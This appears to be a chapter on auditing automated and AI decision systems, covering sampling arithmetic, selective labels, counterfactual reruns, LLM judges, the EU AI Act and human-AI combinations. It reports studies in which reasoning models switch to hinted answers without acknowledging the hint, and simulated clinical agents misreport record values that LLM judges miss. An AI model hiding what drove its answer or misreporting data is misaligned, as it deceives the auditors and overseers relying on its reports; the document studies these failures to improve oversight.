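Lawsuits, journalists and campaigners exposed many of the faults in these scandals, often years after the faults began. An audit is meant to find such faults earlier by comparing a sample of decisions with the right answers. The auditors choose the cases, establish the right answer to each, look for the cause of any errors, test the repair, and start again when the system changes.

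### How many cases to check

Suppose auditors pick n decisions at random from a system that gets a share p of them wrong. The chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

That comes to 299 cases at an error rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. By the same formula, a sample of n cases with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/n, since ln 0.05 is about −3. An agency that checks 100 decisions and finds no errors can be fairly sure only that its error rate is below 3%, which in the running example could still mean nearly 300 wrong decisions.

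These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error they look at. If they recognise 60%, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.6%, and they need 498 cases. If they recognise 10%, they need 2,995. Reading fewer files more carefully can therefore save time. Auditors who could raise their catch rate from 10% to 60% by spending twice as long on each file would finish in a third of the time.

The sample also has to cover the whole period. If a faulty update takes effect in March, checking files from February won't reveal it, however many are checked. Appeals can't replace a random sample, as Michigan showed when it reversed 44,000 penalties that had not been appealed.

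### Sampling by group

In the running example, the system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Suppose they all fall among 200 claimants of one type, such as people with part-time earnings, so that half of those claimants get the wrong decision. A random sample of 299 files still has about a 95% chance of including an error, but on average it will contain only about six of these claimants and three errors. The auditors will report an error rate of about 1%, which is accurate for the system as a whole but far below the 50% rate for claimants with part-time earnings.

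If half the decisions in a group are wrong, five files from that group are enough to find an error, because the chance that all five are right is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The auditors don't know which group has the errors, so they have to sample from every group. If the agency divides its claims into 50 types, five files from each makes 250, which is fewer than a random sample of all claims would need.

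Sampling within the group saves much more work when the group is smaller. If only 20 claimants had part-time earnings and ten of them got the wrong decision, the auditors would need a random sample of about 2,600 of the 10,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Five files from the group would still be enough.

One error in a group isn't proof of a shared fault. If a system made scattered errors in 1% of cases, a sample of 250 files would contain at least one error about 92% of the time. Auditors who find one should therefore pull more files from the same group. To estimate an overall error rate, they must weight each group's result by the group's size, because equal samples would otherwise give rare types of claim too much influence.

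Choosing the groups is harder than doing the arithmetic. For a fixed-rule program, the rulebook is a good place to start, since each exemption identifies people the code might treat wrongly. But auditors who group claims by one feature at a time can still miss a fault that affects only claimants with both part-time earnings and a foreign pension. Groups are harder to choose for LLMs. If LLM errors are as scattered as Schneier and Sanders believe, they may not follow any category an auditor would think of.

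### Finding out what the right answer was

For a benefits claim, a second caseworker can usually work out the answer from the file and the rules. She should do this before she sees the system's decision, so that it doesn't sway her. A prediction about whether a borrower will repay a loan can't be checked this way, because the answer depends on later events, and a lender that refuses him will never find out. The decision therefore determines which outcomes anyone sees, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem.

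Selective checking can produce the same distortion in a benefits office. Suppose the agency approves 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000. Later income checks on the approved claims show that 80 were wrong, an error rate of 1%. Nobody rechecks the refusals. If 10% of those were also wrong, the audit missed 200 errors, each of which denied benefits to an eligible person, and the true error rate across all 10,000 claims is 2.8%.

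The agency can fix this by reassessing a random sample of refusals, but a lender can't, because the file doesn't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could approve a few applicants at random whom it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but a court couldn't release defendants at random. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences that already exist between decision-makers. If an office assigns cases at random, its most lenient officer will approve many applicants whom stricter colleagues would have refused, and those applicants' outcomes can be observed. The outcomes for applicants whom even the most lenient officer would refuse remain unknown.

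Some outcomes take years to appear. By the time a hospital knows which cancers its classifier missed, it may have replaced the classifier, and the audit would then describe a system no longer in use.

Existing human work can be an unreliable answer key for auditing an AI system. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes on 98 consultations, drawn from two public collections, with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A doctor may leave a detail out on purpose, so these weren't all mistakes. But an auditor who scored AI-written notes against the clinicians' notes could mark the AI wrong for recording something the patient said.

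Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts instead. They tested their method of extracting facts on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of 650 known facts.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Once auditors have found an error, they need to find its cause. With a fixed-rule program, a programmer can step through the code. An LLM will explain its answer if asked, and reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but that text may not describe what produced the answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the relevant information in the question reaches the answer through the written reasoning. If a fact changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning, auditors who rely on the reasoning will miss part of the cause.

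In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 reasoning models with published weights the same 498 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and another offered an answer key obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

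Models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers after seeing one. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently better. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79% of the time, the professor 54% and their supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

These rates are approximate. A second method of classifying the same responses gave 83% overall instead of 70%. Some of the switches may also have been accidents, because an LLM's answers can vary between runs even at settings meant to prevent it, and an answer that changes by chance will sometimes match the hint. In those cases the hint had no influence, so the reasoning did not omit one. This matters most for hints that seldom worked, such as the supposed earlier answer, which was followed by a switch in only about 11% of runs. Its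 35.5% rate could therefore be well below the true figure.

A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning and 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are often brief and omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an agency that stores only the decision letter loses the better evidence.

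In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary models. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading, but the omission of a fact is weak evidence that the fact didn't matter.

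Training can make a model's reports about itself more accurate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two LLMs on example choices that followed hidden weights, such as how much a flat's size should count against its price. The weights the models reported using had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights they actually used, which rose to about 0.75 after further training on accurate self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that the training may have stored a description of the model's preferences, which the model repeats without access to how it reached a particular decision. Such a description would be least useful for decisions that departed from the usual pattern, which are often the ones under audit.

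### People's reasons

Caseworkers' explanations have a similar weakness. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what influenced a judgement, so they name a plausible cause. In one experiment they describe, writing essays against their own opinions shifted participants' views. When researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, participants gave their new views. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a later experiment in which many people didn't notice they had been handed a face they hadn't chosen, and gave reasons for choosing it.

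More recent work has found people's accounts of their own choices to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or films that differed in nine ways, then report how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly. People also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices.

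Results were worse for a more important decision. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents chose between schools, and in 16% of cases the weights they said they used would have led them to a different school.

The two LLMs in *Self-Interpretability* scored 0.46 and 0.40 when they reported weights they hadn't been taught, which was worse than the people choosing homes or films. After training, they scored 0.71 and 0.70, about as well as the people. None of these tests involved a legal or medical decision. They give an auditor some reason to listen to a caseworker's explanation, but not to accept it unchecked.

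### Rerunning a decision with one fact changed

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can be easier to investigate than a person, as long as the law makes its owner keep the right records. An investigator with access to the algorithm can change an applicant's sex in the input, leave everything else the same and see whether the output changes. This test isn't possible with a manager, who can't forget the applicant's sex and decide again.

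Suppose the system refuses a claimant who earned $150, which is below the $200 exemption, and gives her savings as the reason in its letter. The auditors run the claim again with her earnings set to zero. If the system now approves it, the refusal depended on her earnings, despite the reason given in the letter.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether authors' affiliations swayed two LLMs reviewing 165 conference papers. Each model scored the same papers with the affiliations removed, replaced by prestigious universities, and replaced by obscure invented ones. The average scores out of 10 were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 for one model, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 for the other. The affiliations evidently made no real difference, although studies have found that prestige does sway human referees.

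An editor can run a version of this test on people by sending different versions of a paper to different referees. That can reveal a bias in the group, as Nahar and colleagues' experiment with authorship labels did. It can't show what determined one referee's decision on one paper, because she would remember the first version when she read the second. Machines have an advantage here because an auditor can rerun them on altered versions of the same case, without having to trust any explanation.

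Changing one fact in a file and rerunning the program is a test with limits, even when the program is simple. If the auditors change a claimant's surname but leave her address, the address may carry much of the same information. A changed file may also describe somebody who couldn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work history. And a rerun can show that a fact affected the decision without showing whether it should have.

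Random variation is a bigger problem. Suppose an LLM refuses a particular claim on 10% of runs. Two identical runs will disagree 18% of the time, so a different answer after one rerun proves little. If the model refuses the claim on 50% of runs with the claimant's real earnings and on 30% with earnings of zero, the auditors need about 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they will know only how much her earnings raise the probability of a refusal, not whether this refusal was due to her earnings or to chance.

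Model updates can make the test impossible. When Young tested DeepSeek-R1, it acknowledged hints 75% of the time, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. The new test used more explicit hints and broader criteria, but the hosting service may also have changed the model between the two studies. A claimant's lawyer has little chance of explaining such a difference in a private model if researchers can't explain it in a well-known public one.

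To rerun a decision, auditors need the same version of the model, its settings, its instructions, every document it used and the claimant's data as they stood on the day of the decision. An agency that runs its own classifier can store all of this, but one that rents an LLM from another company may have only the input and output text, and the developer may retire the model before the appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument is therefore considerably weaker for rented LLMs than for fixed-rule programs and classifiers that the agency controls.

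### Testing the repair

When an agency thinks it has fixed a fault in an automated system, it can run its old cases through the repaired system and list every decision that changed. For example, if the fault was a missing earnings exemption, only decisions on claimants with earnings should change. A change in any other decision suggests that the repair had a side effect.

Before measuring the effect of a repair to an LLM system, auditors need to know how many decisions change when the same system is run twice. The LLMs that Fox and colleagues used to check clinical notes gave the same verdict on the same note about 93% of the time. If a benefits system varied that much, roughly 700 of 10,000 decisions would change on a second run without any repair.

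Confirming a repair takes many more cases than finding the fault. Five files were enough to expose an error rate of 50% among claimants with part-time earnings. But if the auditors check five files after the repair and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 45%. To show that it is below 1%, they would need 299 random files. There are only 200 such claimants, so the auditors should recheck all 200. The next routine audit should use new cases, in case the developers have adjusted the system to get the old ones right.

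Every later change to the model, its instructions or the benefit rules can introduce a new fault. If the supplier updates the system monthly and each update requires checking 299 files, someone must carefully read 3,588 files a year. That workload makes it attractive to have another LLM read them instead.

### Automated judges

An automated judge is an LLM that reads another system's work and reports problems. Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges check AI-written clinical notes. Their main test used 495 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. Eight versions of a judge read each note alongside the transcript of the consultation. The judges scored the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would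 give 50%.

An auditor has no correct version of a note to compare it with. Judges told to look for omissions and give a yes-or-no verdict on single notes flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the perfect notes.

Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes didn't help much. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of correct notes, while doing it in a single request flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the omissions, especially when the note mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere.

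The weakness may depend partly on the model and how much reasoning it is allowed. The main judges had to answer without extended reasoning. Without the list of facts, a judge from another developer did better, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of correct ones. Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since their company, Composo, runs one of the tested judges in its service. They suggest that people don't share the weakness, but the earlier experiments with physicians and with Park and colleagues' readers gave conflicting evidence. A benefits agency would do better to have the judge check the exemptions one at a time, since a general question about whether the decision is right will probably not reveal a missing one.

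Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, examined what evidence an LLM judge needs. She planted 416 faults in the work of AI agents that look up test results and order treatment in a simulated hospital record system. The faults included orders for the wrong patient, doses ten times too high and skipped laboratory checks. Six judges then assessed the faulty runs and the correct originals.

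Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. When they could also see the agent's actions, the record system's responses and the agent's reasoning, they flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones. Seeing the reasoning did not help judges overall, and it made them worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a value. In nine of the 40 verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge noted that a value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. MedGemma, the judge built for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses and was the only judge to miss any.

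A rule-based program that compared each run with the full patient record caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, slightly more than the roughly 96% expected if their misses had been independent (1 − 0.29 × 0.13). Littlewood and Miller described this kind of difference in theory. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but no wrong medical codes, while the judges caught every wrong code. Combining the judges with each other helped much less than combining them with the program, because the judges' errors largely overlapped.

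One checker or the other caught every fault of the other seven types, so the remaining misses must all have been misreported values. About a fifth of the misreported values therefore got past both checkers.

The 97% is probably higher than a hospital could expect, because Ghafouri wrote both the faults and the rules, and real errors may not fit any of her eight types. Every correct run in the experiment had already passed the rule-based program, so the experiment couldn't measure the program's false alarms.

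LLMs did much worse with long, unstructured documents. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 research papers, and the two models that reviewed them found 12.1%. Telling the models to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described the figures anyway. Both models were well behind the leading ones of 2026, so newer models might do better.

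Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Such a judge could still save a benefits agency a lot of work. If the agency's system made 100 errors in 10,000 files and the judge caught 85 of them, with 25% of its warnings correct, staff could check about 340 files instead of all 10,000.

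The 15 errors the judge missed would be scattered, unmarked, among 9,660 decisions, and the auditors would have to read about 1,750 of those for a 95% chance of finding even one. It takes less work to plant known errors in the files and count how many the judge flags. The agency should also avoid a judge that closely resembles the system under audit, because LLMs tend to overrate answers from models like themselves.

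### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that supply and use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that people can oversee and override them, and it mentions automation bias as a danger those people should know about. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision made with such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

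These duties are not enough to let an auditor rerun a decision. An agency that deletes its logs after six months can't reconstruct a decision that a claimant disputes a year later, and a log of events may not include the model itself. The right to an explanation also doesn't include a test of whether the explanation is true. An LLM could explain a refusal clearly but omit the fact that caused it.

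Most of the duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and warns companies not to count on another extension.

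The amendments to the Act didn't postpone Article 86, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply until the new dates, so Article 86 probably has little effect before then.

An agency can't necessarily avoid the duties by having an official sign each decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports, in the context of employment, that draft European Commission guidance considers how much the system actually influences the outcome. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

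The Act also leaves out most fixed-rule programs. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover programs like those behind Robodebt and Horizon.

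## Combining human and machine judgement

So far in the running example, the benefits agency has had to choose between its caseworkers and its system. It could instead use both. If they make errors on different claims, the two together could make fewer errors than either alone, which researchers call complementarity.

### What a perfect combination could gain

Suppose the caseworkers and the system each decide all 10,000 claims, and every answer is yes or no. The caseworkers get 200 wrong and the system gets 100 wrong, and 60 claims appear on both lists. The caseworkers are then right on 40 claims that the system gets wrong, and the system is right on 140 that the caseworkers get wrong. Somebody who always knew whose answer to use would make only the 60 shared errors. In general, the best accuracy that such a choice can reach is

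$$\text{ceiling} = P(\text{machine right}) + P(\text{only the person right})$$

Its gain over the better decider is the number of cases that only the weaker one gets right, here 40 claims.

To get near the ceiling, the agency needs its caseworkers and system to make different errors, and it needs a way to tell which to trust. It can see the 180 claims on which they disagree, but not whether the caseworkers or the system is right. If it always sides with the system, it makes the system's 100 errors and gains nothing from the caseworkers. To do better, it has to identify a group of disagreements in which the caseworkers are right more than half the time.

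### People and models on the same questions

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both the ceiling and how close practical methods come to it. They used 3,957 questions from eight sets, most of them about supervising AI systems. One set is about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse, and another is about whether a chatbot's message is deceptive. The 416 people they recruited online gave 35,613 answers. Three people answered each question without AI assistance, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that committee's answer.

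Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The committees were right on 12.7% of the questions where Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0%. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and those of a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. People were therefore a more useful second opinion for Sonnet than Gemini was, although they were less accurate.

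The ceiling overstates what anybody could achieve, because it counts lucky guesses. A person who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will be right on about half of those the model gets wrong, but no rule can identify which half. One set of questions asks which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. On its test portion, the committees were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, close to chance, yet the ceiling was 70%. Two random guessers would have a ceiling of 75%. Random guessers' errors are also uncorrelated with a model's, so the 0.41 may partly reflect noise in people's answers.

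Some of the differences were clearly not due to chance alone. In one group of robot tasks, people refused 63 that Sonnet accepted, and the people were right on 48. A rule that sided with the refusal would have corrected 48 of Sonnet's errors and added 15 new ones, but it would still need testing on new tasks.

Shi and colleagues mostly tried more general rules, called routers, for choosing between the two answers. One router uses whichever answer has the higher confidence, and another uses the person's answer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best router for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or model alone, whichever was better. The results were slightly better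 when all the test questions were pooled. The best router for Sonnet and unassisted people then scored 68.0%, one percentage point above Sonnet alone, against a ceiling of 79.1%.

AI assistance made people's answers less useful for correcting the model. One method showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the questions Sonnet got right. By the formula above, the ceiling fell from 78.0% to about 72%. In the other method, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

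The list of answers was supposed to help people notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong, so it came in random order and without confidence scores. On deception questions where the top answer was wrong but the list included the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues left out question sets that a model found easy, so ordinary work probably offers less to gain. Their raters were not professional reviewers. The researchers also didn't assign people to assistance at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a less able group should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong, and the assisted groups did worse only where it was wrong. The assistants couldn't search the web, although the models they stood in for could on two of the sets, so some of the advice was worse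 than the model's own answer would have been.

### When advice helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone.

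When people were better than the machine, the combination of the two beat people alone by 0.46, but when the machine was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which the AI system was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Ceiling if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
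| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures (1 − 0.27 × 0.45 for the reviews). Together, people and the AI gained nine of the 14 points available on birds but lost four on reviews, where there was more to gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. If so, human review will add least where the machine is much better than the reviewer, which is also where an agency is most likely to want the machine.

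In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision, so these averages are a better guide to machine advice than to other ways of combining the two. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because when two sources are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, and the combination is compared with that higher score.

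Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern held in an almost entirely new set of studies.

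### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, tested a combination in ordinary practice. In the standard group, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. In the other group, a trained classifier first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see the classifier's findings. The combination reduced the reading workload by 44%, which implies that about 12% of mammograms had a second reading.

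*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover the two years after screening. The counts below are from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
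| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (found after a clear result, before the next screening) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support wasn't appreciably worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

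The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening overstates the benefit of AI support. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers, those that appeared in the next two years, fell by only 11, from 93. Most of the other 65 extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. Even with 93 interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised the share to 78%. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them did some good. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer aggressive interval cancers in the AI group.

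These results are consistent with the pooled experiments. MASAI had no group in which the classifier worked alone, so it can't show that the combination beat the better of radiologists alone and the classifier alone. It shows that one or two radiologists with a classifier did at least as well as two without one, with much less work. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations usually beat people alone.

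The workflow probably helped too. In most of the pooled experiments, the person had to accept or reject an answer. In MASAI, the classifier's score mainly determined how many radiologists read the mammogram, and even with a low score, one radiologist could still find the cancer. In *Performance across different versions*, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, so second readings went to the group with most of the detectable cancers. A woman recalled by mistake also has further tests before anyone treats her for cancer, whereas a claimant refused by mistake may not have her case reviewed unless she appeals.

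The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Hospitals with less experienced radiologists may get worse results.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A caseworker who decides a claim before she sees the system's answer can't copy it. This design relies on low correlation between her errors and the system's. Assistance seems to have reduced independence in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and deciding first protects it. They suggest this design as a remedy but didn't test it.

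In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had seen a problem. This worked better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

In the agency's case, a supervisor could settle the 180 disagreements between the caseworkers and the system, but she would never see the 60 claims that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about two claims. The error correlation is about 0.42, close to what Shi and colleagues measured on much harder questions. The system is right on 140 of the 180 disagreements, so unless the supervisor settles more than 78% of them correctly, the agency would do better to follow the system every time.

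Shared errors therefore limit the benefit of this design, and a supervisor who defers to the machine can cancel that benefit. The design is also expensive because caseworkers still have to decide every claim, and the agency presumably bought the system to save that work.

A simpler version has no supervisor and lets the first person revise her answer, but then she needs to interpret the machine's confidence correctly. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) had people judge loan applications, see a classifier's estimate of the chance of repayment, and then revise their judgements if they wanted to. Calibrating the estimates did not bring people's decisions into line with them until Nizri and colleagues also adjusted for the way people tend to discount high probabilities. By the formula they used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%, so the display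 has to overstate high probabilities for people to interpret them correctly. But people who follow the classifier more closely will also follow more of its errors.

### Referring uncertain cases

The agency can avoid most of the duplicate work by letting the system decide claims and referring only its low-confidence decisions to caseworkers. Referral relies on discrimination, because the low-confidence decisions have to include most of the wrong ones. Errors made with high confidence are not referred, so caseworkers cannot correct them.

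Many of Shi and colleagues' routers failed because the models made confident errors. The study measured Sonnet's confidence partly by asking each question five times and checking how often the answers matched. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a router that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer. One router for Gemini never chose the human answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration but didn't reliably improve their discrimination.

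Referral also fails if people do no better than the machine on the cases they receive. Among questions where Sonnet's five answers varied, people did better on those about culture, where they were right in 33 disagreements and Sonnet in 17. Sonnet did better on a set of reasoning questions, where it was right in 17 disagreements and people in 11. If a claim is difficult for the system because the file is ambiguous, the caseworker may well be guessing too. Before the agency relies on referral, it should check how often caseworkers decide the referred claims correctly.

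A router that compares two confidence levels also needs people's confidence to be informative. In Shi and colleagues' data, agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Training can improve people's calibration to some extent. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices learned to judge whether white blood cells were cancerous. Those who practised with a classifier that understated its confidence were better calibrated when they later worked alone. Those who practised with a well-calibrated and nearly certain version of it didn't improve. However, the first group had mostly learned to express less confidence in all their judgements, which wouldn't help a router much.

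### Dividing the work by type of error

If the agency knows in advance that the system is better at arithmetic and its caseworkers are better at judging medical evidence, it can assign those tasks accordingly, without needing a confidence score for each case. This relies on low error correlation, with the system and the caseworkers failing on different parts of the work that the agency can identify beforehand.

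Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, tested whether errors divide in this way. Three small LLMs and a research assistant each copied information from 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis into a database with 185 fields. The best model was right on 97% of dates and 93% of numbers, but only 80% of free-text fields and 77% of fixed-category fields, where it had trouble with negation and clinical terms. The research assistant seldom misunderstood the medicine. A typical mistake was to read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not split it across its three fields. Li and colleagues therefore propose that the LLM draft the whole record, software check it for mechanical errors, and a person review the fields that need interpretation.

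The overall scores make this less attractive. The assistant was right on 98.4% of fields and the best model on 86.0%, or about 3 errors per report against 26. (The model's scores by field type would average only about 78%, so some of the reported figures must be wrong or use different scoring.) Only eight fields held dates or numbers, and the model made about one error in them for every two reports. If all the assistant's errors were in those eight fields, giving those fields to the model would cut the total from about 3 errors per report to about 0.5. Li and colleagues don't report the assistant's accuracy by field type, so the real gain could be much smaller or zero. The assistant would still have to fill in the other 177 fields, and a simple program could check whether a measurement has three parts.

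Rules for dividing work may not transfer from one task to another. Shi and colleagues gave an LLM written rules, based on an earlier study, for deciding from the question alone whether a person or a model should answer. One rule assigned people any fact they could look up on the web. Across the eight sets of questions, following the rules scored about one percentage point lower on average than using the model alone, a difference that could be chance, and seven points lower on the culture questions. The boundaries between the rules' categories were also unclear. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, 20 of 54 logic puzzles switched between person and model because the LLM reclassified them from "mechanical execution" to formal reasoning or the reverse.

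The wider evidence on dividing work between people and AI is encouraging but limited. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in other ways. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed the division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily have been due to chance.

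### Adding a different kind of checker

Sometimes neither the person nor the machine can find an error, because the evidence they have doesn't show it. A checker that uses different evidence can catch more of those errors and is less likely to fail on the same cases.

In *Performance across different versions*, the classifier had given its top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a clear result. But the score alone wouldn't have helped radiologists much. If about 12% of women get the top score, as the MASAI workload suggests, fewer than one in 100 women with both a top score and a clear result would develop an interval cancer. A radiologist who looked at the same image again would have good reason to dismiss the warning, and some of the tumours may not have been visible on it.

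*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can find tumours that mammography misses, particularly in women with very dense breast tissue. Offering it to everyone takes too many resources, so Swedish researchers used AI to choose women with normal mammograms who were at high risk, according to Gudmundsson (2026) in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that, among the women chosen, the rate of "early detection failure" in those who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate in those who didn't. The benefit across a screening programme should be smaller, because some women decline the scan. In an earlier Dutch trial, interval cancers fell by half among all the women invited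 for an MRI and by more than 80% among those who had one.

This design also depends on the AI's ranking, because women it ranks low don't get an MRI. Ghafouri's combination of a rule-based program and LLM judges avoided this problem by having both check every run, which is affordable for software but not for MRI.

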